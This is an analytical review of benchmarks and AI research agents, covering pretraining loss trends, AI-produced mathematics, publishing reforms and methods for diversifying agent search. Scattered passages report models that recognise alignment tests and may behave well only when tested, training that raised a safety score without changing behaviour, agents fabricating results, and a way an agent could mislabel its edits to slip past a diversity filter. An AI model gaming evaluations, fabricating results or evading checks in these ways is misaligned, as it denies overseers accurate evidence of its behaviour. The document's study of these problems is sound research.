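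In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed these figures for METR, which evaluates AI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If a model typically gave the right token a probability of 50%, a year of progress at the old rate would raise that to 51%, and a year at the new rate would raise it to 58%.

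AI was doing a growing share of laboratories' research in this period, but that may not be why the loss fell faster. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the website LessWrong, gw (2026) offers a simpler explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem, applied two years of mostly human research all at once, and used computing power it had not yet been able to use. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described a model from about March 2026 as the product of two years of research, which fits this account.

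The comparison also starts from an unusually slow period. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved greatly in those years, but nearly all the progress came from later stages of training, which the loss does not measure. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss even though o3 scored 149 on a general index of capability and GPT-4o scored 127. The difference came largely from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers.

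OpenAI did not advance by chasing pretraining loss alone. A laboratory that had judged all its research by that measure would have seen little reason to work on reinforcement learning. Conversely, the break in the loss trend does not appear in two broader indexes of capability, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use extra output, such as long reasoning.

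Progress in pretraining also came from work that a traditional benchmark would not have rewarded. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with every combination of the public training methods and public text collections of 2019 to 2025. Better methods reduced the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 3.7, and better data reduced it by a factor of 12. MNIST and ImageNet came with fixed training data, so a similar benchmark for pretraining would have rewarded only the better methods. The experiments were small and the tests fairly easy, so the proportions may differ for the largest models.

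### Famous problems in mathematics

The other area is mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in a single year was four. One of the 2026 results was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic completed in November with the help of Claude models.

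*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes OpenAI's release in October of papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that it had given to a model. The problems came from most areas of mathematics, and the results were not the small, safe steps that benchmarks are supposed to encourage. The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing.

Only 21% of OpenAI's results were counterexamples, single cases that refute a general statement, even though a program can check many cases quickly. In djbinder's count of the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

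Mathematics suits automated research because a proof is either valid or not. A program such as Lean can check every step, and 42% of OpenAI's results came with a complete Lean certificate. If a laboratory tests a hundred equally good image classifiers and reports the best score, luck will inflate that score, but a proof that passes the check is valid however many other attempts failed. People still have to make sure that the formal statement matches the original problem, but otherwise the measure and the goal are nearly the same, so Goodhart's law has little effect.

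Neither pretraining nor mathematics shows what happens when researchers lack such a measure. The mathematics count is also drawn from problems that people had already stated and written papers about, so it could not include new questions.

David Bessis, a former mathematician, thinks that counting theorems misses the point of mathematics. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston's view that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding". Bessis says that one of his own best theorems took only a few pages to prove once he had the right preliminaries. An AI agent that looks for proofs of existing statements would get no credit for working out such preliminaries.

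The new proofs may still lead to understanding. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 papers could use them for many new purposes, but that work is still to come. It is also hard to tell how varied the model's search was, because only ten of the proofs came with the prompts and a summary of what the model had tried.

### Research without an agreed test

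Lotfi and colleagues argue that some of the most important questions about AI have no measure as good as a proof checker. For most of the field's history, they write, researchers asked whether machines could behave intelligently, but they increasingly ask whether machines can do so while being aligned (acting as people intend), interpretable and safe. People are still discussing what counts as aligned or safe, and only discussion can settle it, whereas a translation or a diagnosis can be right or wrong regardless of who judges it.

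This is why they do not accept the past success of benchmarks as a guide for safety research. Nobody has shown that a rising safety score means a safer system in the way that a rising ImageNet score meant a better image classifier. If researchers adopt safety benchmarks anyway, they may stop looking for the right criteria.

One objection is that intelligence had no agreed criterion either, yet the speech contests led to progress by setting a narrow task that anybody could score. Safety researchers can do some of this too, for example by checking whether an agent deleted files that its user had told it to leave alone. It is much harder to check whether an agent should have refused an instruction, because reasonable people disagree. The difference between the two questions therefore seems partly one of degree, although Lotfi and colleagues consider it a difference in kind.

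Safety tests have a further weakness, which is that models may recognise them as tests. MNIST did not have this problem, because a handwritten digit looks the same whether or not it is part of a test. Girit, Hariharan and Shor, in METR's *Notes* (2026), examined 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. They found that recent models are increasingly able to tell alignment tests from capability tests, often because the setting looks fake or the task looks like a trap. A model that recognises an alignment test might behave well only during the test. The study did not show that models do this, but the possibility makes a good score weaker evidence of alignment.

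In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic describe several ways they tried to reduce misbehaviour in older Claude models. Training a model directly on cases like those in a safety test improved its score on that test but not its behaviour in separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, a different task from the test, reduced its misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero.

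The first result supports the warning by Lotfi and colleagues. An automated research agent that kept every change that raised the test score would have kept the direct training and reported a success.

But the experiment also counts against the stronger claim that measurement cannot guide this kind of research. Kutasov and colleagues found the problem by measuring again, using audits as a held-out evaluation. They could see that one kind of training had failed to carry over without having a complete definition of alignment. The audits would lose this value if an agent could see their results and optimise against them, and they can only detect problems their designers thought to look for.

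### Where the automated effort goes

Laboratories might direct agents mostly to questions that have a score, even if agents are also useful for questions that don't. Two figures on the speed of research don't settle this, because neither shows which questions the extra work was meant to answer. Davidson (2026) concludes in *Updates from METR report* that AI labour has already made AI research about twice as fast. METR's *Notes* also mention Anthropic's report that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI.

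AI may speed up research unevenly because agents can check their own work on scored tasks, while people have to judge the results of other tasks. Even in programming, tests capture only part of what people want. METR found that maintainers would reject about half of recent agents' code changes that pass the SWE-bench Verified tests. If people must review everything the tests miss, the parts of research without a good test will speed up less.

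Suppose a laboratory splits its output equally between questions with a score and questions without one. If agents quadruple its output on scored questions and increase its output on unscored ones by half, the unscored share falls from 50% to 27%, even though the laboratory does more unscored work than before.

That would still be a gain in most sciences, but safety research may be different because it has to keep up with the systems it is meant to make safe. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that uncertainty about alignment is a reason to avoid letting AI systems improve themselves without human oversight. If work on capabilities becomes four times as fast and work on oversight only one and a half times as fast, the gap between them will widen even though both speed up.

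Laboratories also respond to measures that serve as limits. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies agree not to pass certain levels of pretraining loss until they can better understand and monitor their models. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that such a limit would encourage laboratories to get more out of reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss does not measure and which has its own alignment problems. To show how they divide automated effort, laboratories would have to publish how much computing time their agents spend on each kind of project and how much time people spend judging the results.

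## Attempts to widen the search, in the field and in software agents

Journals and conferences have changed some of their rules to accommodate work that sets no benchmark records, but there is little evidence that this has changed what researchers study. Reforms are easier to test in software agents, because an experimenter can change one instruction and rerun the same agent.

### Changes to publishing

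Lotfi and colleagues name several reforms that journals and conferences have already adopted and propose others. The table lists the two groups separately.

| Change | Status |
|---|---|
| A NeurIPS track for papers on datasets and benchmarks | In use since 2021 |
| Guidance that missing the record is no reason to reject a paper | In use at some conferences |
| Judging papers on correctness and significance, not novelty or benchmark gains | In use at the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) |
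| A track for papers that argue a position | In use at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) |
| Gold and Silver titles for reviewers who write good reviews | Introduced by ICML in 2026 |
| Separate rankings for novelty and for benchmark results | Proposed |
| A lottery among papers of nearly equal quality | Proposed for conferences; some research funders use one |
| Treating reviews that engage closely with a paper's ideas as work that others can cite | Proposed |

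Xue and colleagues found that the number of benchmark papers grew after NeurIPS opened its track, which is the closest thing to a measured effect. But language models were also saturating benchmarks faster in those years, which gave researchers another reason to make new ones. And a new benchmark widens research only if other people use it.

Lotfi and colleagues give no evidence that TMLR's criteria or the ICML reforms have changed what people work on. Even if TMLR publishes more papers without record scores than the conferences do, authors may be sending it papers they would have written anyway.

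### Several rankings instead of one

Reviewers usually consider a paper's novelty, correctness and test results, and the conference then combines their judgements into one ranking. Lotfi and colleagues suggest keeping separate rankings and accepting the best papers from each. Suppose a conference has room for two of these three papers:

| Paper | Novelty | Benchmark results | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
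| A | 9 | 2 | 5.5 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 6.5 |
| C | 3 | 9 | 6.0 |

It would accept B and C if it went by the average, but A and C if it took the best paper from each ranking. The second method replaces B, the best all-round paper, with A, the most original. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how often papers like A turn out to be valuable, which nobody knows.

The lottery would apply only to papers that have passed a basic standard and are too close to rank reliably. Lotfi and colleagues argue that reviewers short of time tend to rely on the same easily checked signals, such as benchmark scores. Adding reviewers does not correct a bias they share, but a lottery at least keeps that bias from deciding the close cases. It would also provide evidence the field lacks about how acceptance affects an idea. Because only chance would separate the accepted papers from the rejected ones, later differences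 between the two groups would show the effect of acceptance.

Lotfi and colleagues would also treat strong disagreement among reviewers as a sign that a paper may be challenging the usual way of seeing a problem. That seems too generous. Reviewers also disagree about confusing papers, and in the experiment by Si and colleagues, two groups of experts agreed about which ideas were good only slightly more often than they would have by chance.

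Formal models of science cited by Lotfi and colleagues provide a better argument for protecting separate communities. In these models, well-connected groups of scientists agree sooner, but less connected groups are more likely to reach the right answer. Scientists may all drop a good method if they all hear about an unlucky first result, but in a less connected group, those who haven't heard about the result will keep testing the method.

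### The danger of reviving old disputes

Benchmarks let researchers settle arguments they could not otherwise settle, and weaker comparison could bring those arguments back. Lotfi and colleagues themselves write that the lack of a shared standard before 1987 contributed to repeated cycles of hype and disappointment. Ranking by novelty would again depend on what reviewers find interesting, and reviewers in computational linguistics once used that freedom to favour their own schools of thought. Research on satellite images, with its hundreds of benchmarks, has a milder form of the problem today.

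Lotfi and colleagues reply that they still want evaluation, but of several kinds. Protected work would have to be rigorous, clear or original. It would be protected only for a limited time, and somebody would track what became of it. They admit that nobody can tell a neglected good idea from one that deserves neglect. The time limit would keep bad work from being protected permanently, but it would not stop reviewers from favouring their friends' theories.

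The safest reform would still require papers to report benchmark comparisons but would not require them to beat the record. A paper could then be accepted with a score four points below the record, and readers would know how far behind the method was.

Another objection is that reform is unnecessary because rich laboratories can already ignore benchmarks and do transformative work. Lotfi and colleagues answer that a few organisations would then decide which long-term questions anyone studies. Safety questions might be neglected most, because the answers would benefit everybody and give no single company an advantage.

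### Steering an agent towards neglected changes

The best-tested change to an agent is a three-part method that He and colleagues designed to stop autoresearch from making the same few kinds of edit.

One part favours rare kinds of edit. In each round the language model suggests eight edits, and a program sorts them into categories. The program then picks one at random, giving each edit a weight:

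weight = exp(−ln p(c) / τ)

Here p(c) is the share of the last 20 accepted edits in category c, and τ controls how strongly the program prefers rare categories. He and colleagues set τ to 1, which makes the weight 1/p(c). Suppose seven of the eight suggestions adjust the learning-rate schedule, which accounts for 50% of recent edits, and the other changes the network's design, which accounts for 5%. Each schedule edit gets a weight of 2, and the design change gets 20. The chance of picking the design change is then 20/34, or 59%, instead of one in eight.

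Another part rejects near-repeats. It compares each suggestion's description with those of the last 200 accepted edits and drops the suggestion if its similarity in meaning to any of them is above 0.85.

The remaining part is an outside check. Every ten rounds, a program compares the gain in the in-loop metric with the gain on other tests. If the gap is too large, the program restores the last version that passed. The agent is notified of the failure but never sees the scores.

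He and colleagues tested the parts separately and together. The table gives averages over their four tasks after 300 rounds. Edits are grouped by purpose, and the last column shows how much the number of active groups fell between rounds 60 and 300.

| Version of the loop | In-loop gain (ordinary loop = 100) | Share of gain carried over | Fall in active groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100 | 0.44 | 68% |
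| Favouring rare kinds | 99 | 0.58 | 46% |
| Rejecting near-repeats | 98 | 0.61 | 39% |
| Outside check | 95 | 0.67 | 55% |
| Favouring rare kinds and rejecting near-repeats | 99 | 0.71 | 28% |
| All three parts | 98 | 0.79 | 21% |

The outside check improved carry-over more than any other single part, but it left most of the narrowing in place. It undoes harmful edits without changing what the language model tends to suggest next. The other two parts together did slightly better than the check, although they used no outside test.

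With all three parts, the agent lost less than 2% of its in-loop gain, and its gains on the other tests were 1.7 to 1.9 times as large as the ordinary loop's. So on these tasks, searching widely barely conflicted with raising the score.

The figure of 0.79 could be too high, because the check had used the same tests to decide which versions to keep. He and colleagues therefore also scored the finished programs on tests that no part of the system had read. On those tests, the share carried over was 0.74, compared with 0.41 for the ordinary loop. On SVAMP, the collection of arithmetic problems, the share rose from 0.35 to 0.69.

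Making the language model's word choices more random was a simpler fix, but it hardly helped. The number of active groups still fell by 61%, probably because the model produced more variations on the same few kinds of edit.

Too much pressure for variety also hurt results. When He and colleagues lowered the similarity limit on the instruction task from 0.85 to 0.75, the program rejected many more suggestions, the in-loop gain fell from 8.8 to 7.7 points, and slightly less of it carried over.

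The remedy also worked with a different code-editing program, where the share carried over rose from 0.48 to 0.76. In a test outside machine learning, where an agent had to speed up a program that analyses log files, the share rose from 0.58 to 0.81, but that result comes from only two runs.

The steered agent's edits were varied but not original. Late in one run, the agent removed very short passages from the training data, added a well-known type of layer and made one calculation more precise. Steering can only select from the language model's suggestions, so it can bring back a neglected technique but cannot add one that the model never proposes.

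### Prompting a larger change when progress stalls

Li and colleagues had an AI system, Claude Opus 4.8, design the reform. Claude monitored another model, LongCat 2.0, as it worked on three tasks about speeding up software. Over four rounds, Claude rewrote the agent's opening instructions, added a few standing rules and wrote small programs that step in during a run.

In the new set-up, the agent's instructions were to find out what actually raised the test score, save its best version, and try a larger change when progress stalled. After every five saved versions, it received a reminder to check whether the score had stopped rising. On one task, the agent responded by rewriting its Python program in C, a faster language, and the score rose from about 0.37 to 0.68.

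| Where Li and colleagues tried the new set-up | Change in average score (0-to-1 scale) |
|---|---|
| The three tasks used to design it | +0.12 |
| Other tasks of the same family | +0.06 |
| The same family with another model, GPT-5.5 | +0.03 |
| Unrelated families of task | No clear gain |

The gains shrank as the tests moved further from the three original tasks, so the set-up had partly adapted to those tasks. Li and colleagues also tested all the rules together, so it is unclear whether the prompt to make larger changes caused the gains. Saving the best version would raise the final score even if the agent searched no more widely than before.

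In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), a case study of a single long run, the agent became more cautious after experiments failed, which is a reason to require larger changes rather than just suggest them. The study proposes periodically making an agent try something entirely new, however unlikely it thinks success is, and keeping several rival designs instead of one current best. The study did not test these hypotheses.

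### What happens when agents have less varied ideas

In *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025) tested whether variety causes better results by reducing it. They used MLE-bench, a set of 75 tasks from Kaggle contests. An agent earns a medal on a task if its score would have ranked high enough among the human entrants.

The first comparison covered 11,000 runs with six language models. The three language models that won more medals planned an average of 3.5 different types of model in their first five ideas, while the other three planned 2.8. But a stronger language model might propose more methods and also write better code, so this comparison cannot show that variety helped.

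Audran-Reiss and colleagues therefore used the same language model, DeepSeek R1, throughout the experiment. They asked the normal agents for varied ideas and prompted them to make the first idea simple and later ones more complex. They removed both instructions for the other agents and asked for similar ideas instead. With this change, the share of tasks on which an agent's first five ideas used no more than two types of model rose from 40% to 70%. On 22 tasks, with ten runs of each, the share of attempts that won a medal fell by 6.9 percentage points with one search method and by 8.4 with another.

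This is good evidence that an agent can have too little variety. It is weaker evidence that raising variety above the normal level would help, because the experiment only reduced variety. Removing the cue about complexity may have made some ideas worse as well as more alike.

Results from FML-bench are mixed. In the October 2025 version, Zou and colleagues found that agents with more varied exploration tended to do better. However, the least varied of the three agents was Claude Code, a general programming assistant that differs from the other two in many ways. In the later study, where the agents had the same model and tools, they found no significant link between variety and performance.

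These findings would be consistent if an agent needed a few different starting points but gained little from switching approaches later. The MLE-bench experiment changed the first five ideas, while FML-bench measured variety over the whole run.

### Keeping several kinds of program alive

Some agents keep varied candidates by design instead of asking for them. *GAE* (2026) describes OpenEvolve, which uses a language model to make altered copies of programs. OpenEvolve sorts programs into a grid by chosen features and keeps the best one in each cell.

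For example, the features might be length and memory use. A short program that uses little memory might score 0.6, while a long one that uses a lot scores 0.9. A loop that keeps only the best would discard the first program, but the grid keeps both, and later copies can start from either. OpenEvolve also divides its programs into groups, called islands, which evolve independently and only occasionally exchange members, so an early success can't take over all of them at once.

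*SwarmResearch* (2026) uses a supervising agent to maintain variety. The supervisor can start up to 25 exploring agents but is instructed not to assign them particular ideas, which should keep one model's preferences from shaping every experiment.

How much these designs help depends on the rest of the agent. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* compares greedy, tree-based and evolutionary search on MLE-bench and finds that the results depend heavily on how each search is combined with the operations that change the programs.

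*Heuresis* (2026) compares six search strategies, including a grid, islands and two designed to find unfamiliar ideas. In 3,222 scored runs on three machine learning problems, no idea was rated "Original". A few had only minor similarity to earlier work, and just one of those reached the top ten for quality. The strategies could shift the balance between quality, variety and novelty, but none produced ideas that were both more novel and better.

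The unfamiliar ideas may have scored lower because they competed with well-tuned known recipes, as new methods do on a leaderboard. An agent that judges ideas by their first score would drop them even if they were good.

### Asking for originality

The agents that Tang and Yang studied received different instructions about novelty, and these differences help explain why asking for novelty did not widen the search. The table shows how broad the ideas were and how far they were from the papers the agent started with. The human figure for distance is based on later papers that cite those starting papers.

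| Source of ideas | Treatment of novelty | Distance | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | Asks for one novel idea | 0.265 | 0.546 |
| Co-Scientist | Ranks competing ideas by novelty and other qualities | 0.328 | 0.563 |
| Agent Laboratory | Asks for ideas unlike anything seen before | 0.382 | 0.541 |
| Human papers | – | 0.410 | 0.599 |

Agent Laboratory, with the strongest demand for novelty, moved almost as far from its starting papers as human researchers did, but its ideas were the most alike. An instruction to depart from the literature can send every run in the same new direction. To make ideas vary more between runs, an agent would have to compare its ideas with those from other runs, much as He and colleagues' program compares each edit with earlier ones.

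*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) reports a similar problem with product ideas, which were much less varied when separate GPT-4o sessions each produced one. Giving the model different personas and constraints increased variety, as did having a person choose the problem and the model propose the solution. People working without AI still had the most varied ideas. If this also applies to research, people could add the most variety by choosing the questions, which Tang and Yang's agents rarely changed.

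Training may work better than instructions. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) describes a small model trained to produce creative research proposals. Its proposals covered the equivalent of about 1.4 more categories of research, out of seven, than the untrained model's. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) presents an agent that combines concepts from earlier papers. The methods it proposes are more novel than The AI Scientist's, but not significantly more novel than those of another idea-generating agent. Both results concern the originality of proposals, and AI proposals have lost much of their apparent novelty when people carried them out.

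### Variety as another score to raise

A measure of variety can fail in the same way as a measure of accuracy. Researchers often score a grid like OpenEvolve's by adding up the scores of the best programs in its filled cells:

total = Σ f(best program in cell c)

Ten poor programs that each score 0.2 in different cells give a total of 2.0, more than one program that scores 0.9. If program length is one of the features, an agent could fill new cells by adding useless code.

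The remedy from He and colleagues has a similar weak point. It sorts edits by one-sentence descriptions that the agent can write itself, so an agent could get around the filter by describing a change to the learning rate as something else. There is no sign that this happened, and false descriptions could not have produced the better results on the unseen tests. But nobody had trained the agent to pass the filter. Training a model to score highly for variety would reward false descriptions whenever they raised its score.

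Human authors would face the same temptation. If conferences ranked papers separately for novelty, some would describe existing methods in new terms, and only reviewers who knew the older literature well would notice.

Li and colleagues warn that pushing agents harder towards the same reward may produce more shortcuts instead of better research. They want tasks to reward novelty, validity and generality as well as performance. Rewarding novelty without checking validity could make this problem worse, since an agent can easily fabricate a result that nobody has reported before. *Heuresis* reports 40 confirmed fabrications in 1,628 scored runs.

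For now, using variety to choose which experiments to run seems safer than rewarding an agent for it. Experimenters can then judge the results on tests that neither the agent nor the filter has used, as He and colleagues did.
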